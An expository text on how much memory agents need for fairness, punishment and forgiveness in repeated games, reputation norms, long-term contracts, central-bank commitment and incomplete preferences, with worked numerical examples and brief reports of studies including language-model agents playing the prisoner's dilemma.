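An agent can keep its fairness record small by judging only recent decisions. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) uses a window of this kind, and points out that fairness over a long window doesn't guarantee fairness over shorter periods, or vice versa. If Ella and Sam get doughnuts in the repeating order E, E, S, S, any four in a row are split equally, but some pairs go to one child. If the repeating order is E, E, S, any three in a row are split as evenly as three can be, but Ella ends up with twice as many as Sam.

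Another way is to let old doughnuts count for less. At each step, the server multiplies a customer's total Z by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, and adds whatever the customer has just received:

Z(t) = γ Z(t − 1) + u(t)

If a customer can gain at most u_max per step, the total always stays below

u_max (1 + γ + γ² + …) = u_max / (1 − γ)

With one doughnut per step and γ = 0.9, the total stays below 10, and a doughnut loses half its weight in about seven steps. With γ = 0.99, the total stays below 100, and a doughnut takes about 69 steps to lose half its weight.

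The discounted total has an upper limit but can still take infinitely many values, so it is not value-regular and no finite memory can store it exactly. With γ = 0.9, it even preserves a customer's entire history. A doughnut from k steps ago contributes 0.9ᵏ, which has exactly k decimal places. If two histories of the same length differ, their oldest difference has more decimal places than all the later ones, so the later ones can't cancel it out. After 100 steps, one customer's discounted total can take 2¹⁰⁰ different values and needs 100 bits, while a simple count needs only seven.

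The server therefore has to round the total, which introduces errors. If it rounds to the nearest tenth at each step, 0.4 shrinks to 0.36 and rounds back to 0.4, so an old doughnut never stops counting. If it always rounds down, the stored total for a customer who gets a doughnut at every step stops at 9.1, although the exact total approaches 10. Storing totals in tenths for five customers requires about 10 billion states, compared with 31 for strict turn-taking.

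Even so, discounting can make learning easier. In simulations, a learning program handed out two items per step to ten recipients, two of whom always had high needs. A program given exact totals learned to share well in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it was no fairer than one without memory. Programs given discounted totals still shared well in the long runs, even when judged by the exact totals. A discount factor of 0.9 was enough when the measure of fairness counted every recipient's gains, but the program needed 0.99, which makes the past fade more slowly, when only the worst-off recipient counted.

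These results don't show that a fair server has to forget. Exact totals contain everything the server needs to favour whoever has received the least, but every program trained for the same million steps, and those with exact totals had to learn from numbers that kept growing. The simulations didn't test a memory of the differences between recipients' totals, which would stay small as long as the sharing was fair.

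### Should old imbalances fade?

Newcomers are a good reason to give older doughnuts less weight. Suppose five customers have been taking turns and have each had 100 doughnuts when a sixth arrives. A server who always favours the lowest exact total would give the newcomer the next 100. If the server instead compares discounted totals, with a discount factor of 0.9, the newcomer gets two doughnuts in a row and then waits like everyone else.

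But suppose the server has unfairly refused to serve the sixth customer all year. Their total, exact or discounted, is also zero, so the server can't tell from the totals alone whether a customer has just arrived or has been shut out. If the rule should treat them differently, the server needs to remember more, such as when each customer first came.

Discounting also lets an unfair supplier wait for past shortfalls to shrink in the totals. Suppose country B once received 20,000 fewer doses than A, and the two have received equal shipments since. If the supplier discounts by 10% a month, the shortfall counts as only about 1,600 doses after two years, although B has received nothing to make up for it. Continued favouritism would still show in the discounted totals, but a single large favour would soon barely affect them.

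The supplier could let ordinary imbalances fade and keep a separate record of what it wrongly withheld. That debt would fall only when the supplier repaid it, just as the coffee robot's flag clears only when the coffee arrives. This takes extra memory, and someone has to decide which imbalances were wrongs and which came from bad luck or late arrival.

Some philosophers argue that even debts of this kind can weaken with age. In *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981), George Sher pointed out that as time passes, what victims would have today without the wrong depends more on what they would have done since, which makes it harder to say they are entitled to it. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that changed circumstances can also alter what justice requires, for example if a drought leaves several groups dependent on a waterhole that one of them once took unjustly.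 Neither argument supports a fixed monthly discount. B's claim might weaken if the epidemic ended or if A came to need the doses far more, but a supplier that stores only a discounted total has no record of whether either has happened.

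## Punishing and forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two traders with no outside authority over them can still enforce a bargain if each stops cooperating when the other cheats. To do this, each has to remember that the other cheated, and perhaps how long ago.

Suppose Nora and Omar exchange sealed parcels every week. Each can send the agreed goods (cooperate) or an empty box (defect), and learns what the other did only afterwards. Nora's payoff comes first in each cell:

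| | Omar cooperates | Omar defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nora cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Nora defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. In a single exchange, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer the 3 they each get if both cooperate to the 1 they each get if both defect. If they expect to keep trading, the fear of losing future cooperation can keep them from defecting.

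### Strategies as machines

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) models each player as a finite automaton. Every state has a fixed move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Always cooperating takes one state. *Tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, takes two. So does *grim*, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. A machine that punishes each defection for three rounds and then cooperates again takes four states, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment.

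None of these machines can be smaller, by a result in Kalai and Stanford's *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (1988). After any history, what remains of a strategy is itself a strategy for the rest of the game. The smallest automaton for the original strategy has exactly one state for each different strategy that can remain, much as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Grim leaves only two, "cooperate until the partner defects" and "always defect". The three-round punisher leaves four, one for cooperating and one each for having three, two or one rounds of punishment left. The punishment stages count separately because cooperation resumes at a different time from each.

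### Forgiving on schedule

Let δ be the discount factor, so that a payoff of 1 next week is worth δ now. Suppose Omar plays grim. If Nora defects, she gains 2 this week (5 instead of 3) and loses at least 2 in every later week (1 instead of 3). Defecting doesn't pay if

2 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 0.5. If Omar punishes for only T weeks, the sum stops after T terms:

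δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 1

With T = 1, this would require δ = 1, because Nora gets 5 + 1 over two weeks instead of 3 + 3, the same total but with more of it sooner. With T = 2, the threshold solves δ² + δ = 1, which gives (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. With T = 3, the threshold is about 0.544, and longer punishments bring it closer to 0.5.

| Strategy | States | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
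| Always cooperate | 1 | none |
| Punish for one week | 2 | none below 1 |
| Punish for two weeks | 3 | 0.618 |
| Punish for three weeks | 4 | 0.544 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 0.667 |
| Grim | 2 | 0.5 |

Forgiving after a fixed time takes more memory than never forgiving. Under grim trigger, Omar doesn't need to remember when Nora cheated. If he instead punishes her for T weeks, he needs T + 1 states because he has to count the weeks.

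Tit for tat requires no counting because the offender ends the punishment. Omar cooperates again the week after Nora sends goods, and she receives an empty box in the week she sends them. But this weakens the deterrent, since she can defect once and make amends the next week. Over the two weeks she then gets 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3δ, so she gains nothing by defecting only if δ is at least two thirds.

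A random draw can also replace the count. Suppose that after each week of punishment, Nora and Omar both see the result of a draw that ends the punishment with probability p. Two states are enough, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(2 − p). If punishments last three weeks on average, p is one third and δ must be at least 0.6, compared with 0.544 for exactly three weeks.

A calendar is less useful here. If every punishment ended with the month, Nora could defect in the last week and escape punishment, just as the farm's pump could run on both sides of midnight.

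### How one mistake starts a feud

Suppose Nora and Omar both use the three-week machine, and in week 1 Nora sends an empty box by mistake. Writing C for cooperating and D for defecting, they then play as follows:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | D | C | D | D | D | C |
| Omar | C | D | D | D | C | D |

Week 6 is the same as week 2, so the feud never ends. Each of them earns 7 every four weeks, an average of 1.75 a week instead of 3. The feud continues because Nora's machine responds only to Omar's moves. It has no record of her own defection, so it treats his punishment as a new offence.

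If both machines also responded to their owner's last move, a defection by either player could start the punishment for both. They would defect together in weeks 2 to 4 and cooperate again in week 5. Each machine would still have four states. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, notes that letting machines respond to their owner's moves does not change which outcomes are in equilibrium if players only have to do well on the path they planned. The change matters for *subgame perfect* equilibrium, which requires their strategies to be best replies after every history, including one that begins with a mistake.

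Nora could instead be *contrite*, accepting three weeks of punishment while continuing to send goods. This takes seven states: one for normal cooperation, three for punishing Omar and three for accepting his punishment. Her contrite states can't be merged with normal cooperation, because she must ignore Omar's defections while she is contrite but punish them during normal cooperation.

### Recalling only recent moves

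Another way to limit a player's memory is to let the player recall only the last m rounds. Neyman distinguishes between players who recall only their partner's moves and players who also recall their own.

Omar can't play grim if he recalls only Nora's last m moves, because she can defect once and then cooperate for m weeks, after which he recalls nothing but cooperation. If he also recalls his own moves, one week of memory is enough. He cooperates only if both of them cooperated last week, so after Nora defects he defects too, and he keeps defecting because each week he recalls his own defection the week before. A player who forgets its own moves, like the absent-minded driver in decision theory, can't do this. But if Omar even once sends goods by mistake in a week when Nora does too, he forgives her and cooperates the next week.

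He can also run a three-week punishment by remembering the last three weeks and stopping once he has defected in all three. This takes more memory than he needs, because each week has four possible outcomes and three weeks have 4³ = 64, while the automaton has only four states. Neyman shows that an automaton can always replace a fixed window of recent rounds by using one state for each possible sequence of outcomes in the window.

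A fixed window of recent rounds can't carry out every strategy that a finite automaton can. Suppose Omar overlooks Nora's first defection and punishes the second one forever. An automaton needs three states for this: no defection yet, one defection, and punishing. But Omar keeps cooperating after the first defection, so his own moves don't record it, and a window of any fixed length eventually loses it, as the refund clerk's did.

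### When memory has a price

So far the players haven't cared how much memory they use. Rubinstein assumes instead that they care first about their average payoff, but prefer a machine with fewer states if two earn the same. This preference undermines grim. If both players use it, neither ever enters the punishing state, so Nora prefers to delete that state because she earns the same without it. Omar can then defect without being punished. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and abilities that decay because people don't use them regularly.

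Threats can survive if the players use them. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes a machine with two states, "Showoff" and "Cooperative". It starts in Showoff, where it defects, and moves to Cooperative only if the partner defects too. It then cooperates until the partner defects, which sends it back to Showoff. When two such machines play each other, both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. Neither player can drop a state without earning less.

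That example uses a payoff of 4 for cheating a cooperator, and it fails if the payoff is 5. A one-state machine that always defects would then earn 1 and 5 in alternate weeks. Its average of 3 is the same as for full cooperation, but it uses one fewer state. Adding a second week of Showoff fixes this, because a constant defector then averages only 7/3.

*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) shows that if players prefer simpler strategies, every equilibrium payoff in a symmetric game where each player has two possible moves lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or take turns exploiting each other, but they can't combine the two patterns.

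Rubinstein's 1986 paper goes further and lets players discard a state as soon as they no longer need it. They would then drop Showoff after the first week, and full cooperation would no longer be possible.

### Too little memory to cheat at the end

Suppose Nora and Omar know they will trade for exactly 100 weeks. In week 100 they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in week 99 can change that, so they defect in week 99 too. The same argument applies to each earlier week, so they defect in every week from the first.

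Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that limits on memory can sustain cooperation. In the simplest case, both players play grim and neither can use more than 99 states. Nora gains only if she first defects in week 100, the last week, and that strategy needs 100 states. If she first defects in week 99, she gets 5 + 1 over the last two weeks, the same as the 3 + 3 she would get by cooperating, and if she defects earlier she loses.

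To wait until week 100 to defect, Nora's machine has to count the weeks. Its input is the same each week, because Omar keeps cooperating. If it were in the same state in two different weeks, it would repeat the same cycle of moves from then on, so it would already have defected before week 100. It therefore needs 100 different states. Defecting in the last week would gain Nora 2, but with only 99 states she can't improve on grim, so the two of them can cooperate for all 100 weeks.

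Neyman's theorem covers much larger machines. For any whole number k, cooperation can be nearly complete in a long enough game of N rounds if the limit on each player's number of states is between N^(1/k) and N^k. The average payoff is then within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With k = 3 and N = 1,000, the limits could be anywhere from ten states to a billion, provided that 1,000 rounds is long enough.

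A machine with a billion states could easily count to 1,000, so the equilibrium has to use up the machine's memory on something else. The players begin with an unpredictable sequence of moves, which Rubinstein calls "a password to heaven", and each must remember it to keep the other cooperating. There are 2ᵈ possible passwords of d moves, so a machine that can store any of them needs at least 2ᵈ states. If the password is long enough, the machine has too few states left to work out when cheating would be profitable.

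Limiting the size of the machines no longer makes cooperation possible if the number of states allowed grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In a 100-week game, a machine with 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states could have one for every possible sequence of the partner's earlier moves. It could then carry out any strategy, and the only equilibrium outcome would again be constant defection.

A poor memory made the refund clerk break a rule, but here it helps both traders keep their bargain, because neither can tell when they would gain by breaking it.

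### Judging how people treat others

Nora may also trade with strangers she will never meet again. They can't punish her later, but other people can if they hear what she did. This is *indirect reciprocity*, in which people help those with a good reputation. Researchers usually study it with a donation game, in which donors can give up some of their own payoff to give a recipient a larger benefit. An observer then labels the donor good or bad, and everyone learns the label.

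Three well-known norms assign these labels differently:

| Norm | A donor becomes good by | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | helping anyone | 1 |
| Simple standing | helping anyone, or refusing a bad recipient | 2 |
| Stern judging | helping a good recipient, or refusing a bad one | 4 |

The complexity measure, from *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2018), counts the conditions in the shortest logical formula for a norm. For example, the formula for stern judging, "helped and recipient good, or refused and recipient bad", has four conditions.

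Under image scoring, an observer needs to know only what the donor did. But a donor who punishes a cheat by refusing to help gets a bad label, so punishment harms the punisher. The other two norms also use the recipient's current label, so that a justified refusal doesn't earn the donor a bad one.

That label can depend on events long ago. Suppose Carla refuses Dev, who is good, then Ema refuses Carla, and then Finn refuses Ema. Under image scoring, all three refusers are bad. Under stern judging, Carla is bad, so Ema is good for refusing her, and Finn is bad for refusing Ema. A donor who helps gets the recipient's label under this norm, and one who refuses gets the opposite. Working out Finn's label from a list of events therefore means following the chain back to the start, whereas under simple standing the chain ends at the most recent act of help. A shared record of everyone's current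 label makes this tracing unnecessary, and it needs only one bit per person for any of the three norms.

Santos and colleagues tested whether a longer record would help by simulating norms that can also use the donor's current label and the recipient's previous one, which requires a second bit per person. There are 65,536 such norms. In each simulation, 50 people played the donation game, made occasional errors and tended to copy more successful strategies.

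Stern judging produced cooperation in more than 90% of interactions without using past reputations, and no more complex norm did better. Simple standing sustained high cooperation when strategies could use less information, but not when people could also base their behaviour on past labels. Santos and colleagues attribute this to how donors are judged for helping people whose label was bad both before and now. Under the successful norms, a donor with a good label loses it by helping such a person, while under simple standing the donor is labelled good.

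These results assume that everyone agrees on the labels. Under stern judging, a wrong label spreads, because the next donor who deals with that person gets a wrong label too. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos) cites research showing that when people learn about only some interactions, their opinions of each other can diverge and lead to unjustified punishment.

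Pires and colleagues also trained a program to choose the norm for a simulated population. At each step, the program receives data on a limited number of interactions, but not on the strategies behind them. A donor who helps a good recipient, for example, may help everyone or only good people. In early results, the program learned to sustain high cooperation, but this was harder with data on fewer interactions.

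### AI players with the whole history in view

Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that a player whose partner recalls only the last k rounds never needs to recall more than k rounds to play a best reply. This assumes that the player knows the partner's strategy. Working out that strategy can require a longer record.

Kang also had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. In the instructions, Kang described a contrite rule with three rounds of retaliation and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. The agents saw a list of all earlier moves before every decision, so they didn't have to remember anything. They also had a strong reason to cooperate, because cheating gained 2 points, but the cheater would lose about 5.2 points on average from three rounds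 of retaliation, even when each further round had only a 75% chance of happening.

Kang measured how often the agents cooperated as the rule prescribed in rounds 190 to 200, over 20 games. When the model chose a move directly, the rate was 0%, because both agents had settled into constant defection. The rate was also 0% when the model predicted its partner's next move before choosing its own. It was 99.5% with a third method, in which the model inferred the partner's strategy from the history and a separate program simulated future rounds to find the best reply. When the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, the third method reached 72.7%, compared with 0% for choosing directly and 15% for predicting first.

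## Long-term contracts and central banks: promises summed up in one number

A trader who punishes cheating for three weeks has to remember how many weeks of punishment are left, but not what the cheat did. In the 1980s economists found that something similar is true of long contracts. An employer may want an employee's pay to depend on everything the employee has achieved so far. The employer can often run the best contract of this kind by remembering a single number, how much the employee is still owed, instead of the whole record.

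Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed this for a *principal*, such as an employer, and an *agent*, such as an employee. Their memory state is the total benefit the agent can expect from now on, with later benefits discounted, which economists call the *promised value*. With this state, the best contract applies the same rule in every period.

### What is owed now and what is owed next

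To keep its word, the principal must make the numbers add up from one period to the next:

value owed now = expected benefit now + discount factor × expected value owed next

Suppose Hana sells machines for a firm that owes her 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. This year she gets a benefit of 1, meaning her pay minus the cost of her effort. She is then owed 12 if her results are good and 8 if they are bad, which are equally likely:

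10 = 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 12 + ½ × 8)

The gap between 12 and 8 gives her a reason to work. If slacking cut her chance of a good result from 50% to 25%, it would lower the value she expects to be owed next year by 1, which is worth 0.9 today. So she works as long as slacking would save her less than 0.9 in effort.

Luis starts on the same terms as Hana, but he has a bad year while she has a good one. In the second year they have the same job and the same prospects, but the firm owes Hana 12 and Luis 8. Suppose the firm always gives each worker a tenth of what it owes them, then adds 2 to the debt after a good year and subtracts 2 after a bad one. This rule keeps the equation true at every step.

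| | Owed now | Benefit this year | Owed after a good year | Owed after a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 12 | 1.2 | 14 | 10 |
| Luis | 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 6 |

A Markovian policy would have to treat Hana and Luis alike. But if Hana now has a bad year and Luis a good one, the firm owes each of them 10 and treats them identically from then on. Five years of results can produce 32 histories but only six possible amounts owed, from 0 to 20 in steps of four. The scheme breaks down at 0 because the firm has nothing left to take away.

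Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti worked out in 1990 which values the players in a repeated game can credibly promise each other. Their method starts with a range wide enough to include every possible value. It then removes each value that the players can't produce from some present action and later promises within the range, with everyone willing to play their part. Repeating this step leaves exactly the values that an equilibrium can deliver. If Nora and Omar both play grim with a discount factor of 0.9, they need only two promises, 30 while they cooperate and 10 after a defection:

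30 = 3 + 0.9 × 30

10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10

Defecting would give Nora 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so she prefers to cooperate and get 30.

### A wage that carries the history

Sometimes the last wage paid is the only record of the past needed to set the next one. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm that protects a worker from swings in the market wage, although either can leave at any time and hire or work at that wage instead. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages at which both prefer to stay. Under the best contract, the wage changes only when it falls outside the range for the current market wage, and then by the smallest amount that brings it back in.

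Suppose the range is €18 to €24 an hour in a slump and €26 to €32 in a boom. Mira joins in a slump at €20. The next boom raises her wage to €26, and the slump after that lowers it only to €24. A newcomer who joins in that second slump at €20 earns €4 an hour less for the same work. The firm can work out what to pay each of them next from their last wage and the current market wage. When another boom comes, both move to €26, and from then on their joining dates no longer affect their pay.

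### When one number is not enough

Promised value can replace the history only if the principal knows how the agent would value each possible future contract. In *A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence*, Phelan and Fernandes (1999) point out that earlier work ensured this by assuming that an agent's private information in one period is unrelated to their private information in the next.

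Suppose a worker reports being ill, and an insurer promises them a benefit worth 10 next year if they are ill then, and nothing otherwise. If everyone had a 50% chance of being ill next year, this promise would be worth 5 to anyone, ignoring discounting. But if people who are ill now have an 80% chance of being ill next year, and healthy people have a 20% chance, the promise is worth 8 to someone who is really ill and 2 to a healthy person who lies.

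A flat benefit of 8 would be worth as much to the honest claimant, but it would also be worth 8 to the liar. An insurer that remembered only "8 owed" might pay the flat benefit and remove the deterrent to lying, so it has to remember the 2 as well. Phelan and Fernandes call this requirement a *threat-keeping constraint*. If there are more health conditions that the insurer can't check, it needs a number for each, as well as the worker's latest report.

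Secret savings cause a different problem, because they give an agent less to fear from a pay cut. Werning handles this in *Repeated Moral-Hazard with Unmonitored Wealth* by adding a second number to the memory, the agent's marginal utility, which is how much one more euro would be worth to them.

The principal also needs to know any public facts that affect the future, such as the market wage. A contract with several agents generally needs a promised value for each.

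One number may be enough to motivate Hana but not to keep a particular promise to her. If the firm promised her August off, the number 12 doesn't record that. Any package worth 12 would give her the same reason to work, but only some of those packages include August off. Promised value is an information state for incentives, but it can omit what other rules require, just as the length of the queue did for the refund clerk.

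### What a principal gains by remembering

In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) study a principal who pays an agent over a fixed number of steps and sees the results of the agent's actions but not the actions. They prove that in some cases a history-dependent policy earns the principal strictly more than any Markovian one.

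A small example shows where the gain comes from. A publisher hires a translator for two books. Careful work on each book takes effort she values at €1,000. The publisher can see whether she was careful on the first book but not on the second, where careful work raises the chance of good reviews from 50% to 100%. To make care worthwhile on the second book, the publisher has to offer a bonus of €2,000 for good reviews. Careful work then earns her €1,000 after subtracting her effort, the same as she would expect from careless work with a 50% chance of the bonus.

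If its offer for the second book can't depend on the first, the publisher also has to pay her €1,000 for care on the first, which makes €3,000 in all. A publisher that remembers can offer the bonus only to a translator who was careful the first time. The €1,000 she stands to gain on the second book then makes up for her effort on the first, so the publisher doesn't have to pay for that effort separately and the total falls to €2,000. (This assumes that she follows the plan when she has nothing to gain by departing from it.) The publisher needs one bit of memory to record whether she is owed €1,000 or nothing when the second book begins.

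Bollini and colleagues prove that a single promised value, together with the current state and step, is always enough for the best policy in their model. They also prove that finding a Markovian policy whose value is within a fixed percentage of the best Markovian one is NP-hard. Yet their algorithm finds a nearly optimal history-dependent policy in polynomial time.

The larger set of policies is easier to search, partly because a Markovian policy has to offer the same terms however the agent reached a situation. Changing those terms therefore affects incentives on every path that leads there. With promises, a planner can work backwards from the last step and fill in a table of the most the principal can earn in each situation for each value owed.

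To keep this table finite, the algorithm rounds the promises. With ten steps and promises between 0 and 10, rounding to the nearest 0.01 leaves 1,001 possible promises, which fit in ten bits. The rounding error is at most 0.005 per step, or 0.05 over the contract. But rounding can give the agent a slight reason to disobey. Bollini and colleagues correct this by replacing a small part of each payment with a share of the principal's reward, which brings their interests closer together. If the agent could gain at most ε by disobeying and there are H steps, this correction lowers the principal's total reward by at most (H + 1)√ε. For ten steps and an ε of 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.11, compared with a possible total reward of up to 10.

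Gan, Majumdar and colleagues reach a similar result in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) for a broader model, in which each side has private information and the principal can also act. Their algorithm efficiently finds a nearly optimal history-dependent policy if, at the end of each step, both sides learn everything that happened. They also cite an earlier result for a principal who influences an agent by sharing information over an unlimited time. In that setting, even approximating the best policy that ignores history is intractable unless the agent cares only about the present.

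All of this assumes that the principal will carry out its threats. Suppose good reviews are worth €10,000 to the publisher, and the translator was careless with the first book. Offering the bonus anyway would leave the publisher with €8,000, while withholding it would leave €5,000 on average. If the translator expects the publisher to offer the bonus anyway, the threat has no effect on her. Bollini and colleagues note that in two other studies of such contracts, the principal can't bind itself in advance. In those studies the principal can't use threats, and Markovian policies are enough.

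### The temptation to start afresh

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that governments face the same temptation even when their aims never change. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, the best it can do is protect them, and people who foresee this build. The original plan is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that the planner will later want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Decision theorists call sticking to such a plan *resolute choice*.

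For a central bank, the promises concern inflation. Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, explains the problem with a standard model in which firms set prices partly according to the inflation they expect:

π(t) = κ x(t) + β × expected π(t + 1) + u(t)

Here π is inflation, x is the *output gap* (how far output is above or below its natural level), u is a shock that pushes up prices, and β is a discount factor. The number κ measures how strongly the output gap affects inflation. In the simplest case, the bank wants to minimise the discounted sum of π² + λx², where λ is the weight it gives to the output gap.

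Expected inflation appears in the equation, so a bank can reduce inflation today by promising to keep it low tomorrow. Suppose κ and λ are both 0.5, β is so close to 1 that it can be ignored, and a single shock of 4 percentage points hits in period 1. The table compares a bank that decides afresh each period with one that commits to the best plan:

| Period | Inflation, deciding afresh | Output gap, deciding afresh | Inflation, committed | Output gap, committed | Price level, committed |
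|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | −2.67 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The committed bank spreads its losses over several periods, and they total 8 instead of about 10.7. But the shock has passed by period 2, so if the bank started afresh then, it could have zero inflation and a zero output gap at once. Its only reason to accept a weaker economy is that it promised to, and that promise has already held down prices in period 1.

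### Last period's output gap as a memory

The committed bank needs some record of what it promised. In Woodford's derivation, a quantity m(t) measures the pressure that the price-setting equation puts on the bank's plan. The best plan satisfies two conditions:

π(t) = m(t − 1) − m(t)

λ x(t) = κ m(t)

The term m(t − 1) is the promise left over from the previous period. A bank that starts afresh sets it to zero. By the second condition, the bank can read m from the output gap, and substituting gives a rule without m:

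π(t) = −(λ/κ) × (x(t) − x(t − 1))

In the example, λ/κ is 1, so in period 2 the bank needs to know only that the last output gap was −2. The outlook is the same as if there had been no shock, but the rule requires a different policy because of that gap.

Inflation is the change in the price level p (strictly, in its logarithm), so the rule also means that

p(t) + (λ/κ) x(t) = p(t − 1) + (λ/κ) x(t − 1)

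The quantity on each side never changes. In the table, the price level and the output gap add up to zero in every period. The bank can therefore follow a *price-level target*, comparing the current price level, adjusted for the output gap, with a fixed number. It no longer needs last period's gap, because the published price index is an external record of past inflation.

The two rules are equivalent only if the bank always hits its target. Suppose the bank aims for zero inflation with a steady output gap, but mistakenly lets prices rise by 1%. Under the output-gap rule, it aims for zero inflation again, and prices stay 1% higher. Under the price-level target, it brings them back down. Woodford prefers the price-level target because firms that expect the bank to correct its mistakes raise prices less while it is making them.

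A price-level target and the output-gap rule differ most when interest rates are already as low as they can go and inflation is still below target. Afterwards, the price-level target requires higher inflation for a while to make up the shortfall, while the output-gap rule requires unusually low inflation because last period's gap was negative.

### Averaging inflation over an unspecified period

The US Federal Reserve adopted a looser promise to catch up in August 2020, after years of inflation below its 2% goal. According to its *Guide to changes in the 2020 Statement on Longer-Run Goals* (2020), the committee that sets interest rates sought inflation that "averages 2 percent over time". After inflation had been persistently below 2%, it would "likely" aim for inflation moderately above 2% "for some time".

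The committee didn't say when the average began or how many years it covered. In *New Economic Challenges and the Fed's Monetary Policy Review*, Powell (2020), the Fed's chair, said the Fed was not tying itself to a mathematical formula for the average. Suppose inflation had been 1.5% for four years. One year at 2.5% would bring the two-year average back to 2%, but restoring the average since the shortfall began would take four such years. Someone who had heard the promise couldn't tell whether to expect one year of higher inflation or four.

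A fixed formula can also have odd results. A strict two-year average would require 1.5% in the year after that, then 2.5% again, and so on forever. The vague wording avoided this and left room for judgement, but made it hard to say what would break the promise.

The promise was also one-sided, because the committee described how it would make up for low inflation but not for high inflation. A price-level target would require making up for both.

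Within months, the post-pandemic recovery brought the highest inflation in 40 years, so the Fed never had to aim above 2% to make up for the earlier shortfall. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025) keeps the 2% goal but contains nothing about averages or making up for past misses. In *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, Powell (2025) confirmed that the committee had dropped the "makeup" strategy and said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot "had proved irrelevant". The committee kept the same text in January 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee reaffirms its "Statement on Longer-Run Goals"* (2026).

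This was not simply a broken promise. By 2025 inflation had been above 2% for more than four years, so the Fed had no duty at that point to push it up, and it had never promised to push inflation below 2% after an overshoot. It had also announced in 2020 that it would review its strategy roughly every five years.

But regular reviews can weaken a promise if people expect the bank to start afresh at each one. Woodford points out that a bank's economic model changes all the time. A bank that dropped its earlier commitments with each change would be little better than one that made none. Woodford proposes that the bank choose each new policy from a "timeless perspective", meaning it picks the policy it would have wanted to commit to if it had chosen long ago. The bank can then correct its model while still taking into account that people relied on its old promises.

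Clerc and Boianovsky (2026) argue that Woodford's larger aim was an explicit commitment to a history-dependent rule, and that no central bank has endorsed one so far.

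## Refused options: acting consistently with incomplete preferences

A central bank that starts afresh lets down people who relied on its promises. An agent that has made no promises can also lose out by starting afresh if it has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that it can't rank some options.

Ines owns a piano with a matching stool (A+). She prefers it to the same piano without the stool (A), but she has no preference between either of them and a canoe (B). A dealer offers her the canoe for the piano and stool, and since she has no preference, she may accept. The dealer then offers her the piano alone for the canoe, and again she may accept. She has lost the stool and gained nothing, although she never accepted something she liked less than what she gave up.

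Ines has what philosophers call a *preferential gap* between the piano and the canoe, which is a lack of preference that survives small changes to the options. She is not *indifferent* between them, because if she valued B exactly as much as A+, she would prefer B to A, and she doesn't.

A series of offers like the dealer's is a *money pump*, because it can leave an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Completeness matters because, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved, an agent can be described as maximising expected utility only if its preferences are complete.

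### Never settling for less than a refused option

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that an agent can keep its incomplete preferences and still avoid the loss if it never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Giving something up counts as turning it down.

| Dealer's offer | Options refused so far | What Ines may do |
|---|---|---|
| B for A+ | none | keep A+ or take B |
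| A for B | A+ | only keep B |

She ends up with A+ or B, and nothing the dealer offered is better than either.

Thornley proves that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive preferences, can predict its own later choices and knows the whole *decision tree* (every choice it may face and where each one leads). Suppose Ines has given up R, and the rule now excludes X because X is worse than R. Following the rule would go against her preferences only if everything it still permits were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, everything she could now get would be worse than R, and since she knew the tree, she would have kept R.

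Surprises can break this guarantee. Suppose Ines takes the canoe, but the dealer unexpectedly takes it back and offers her a choice between the piano without the stool and the same piano with a broken key. Both are worse than A+, so the rule forbids both.

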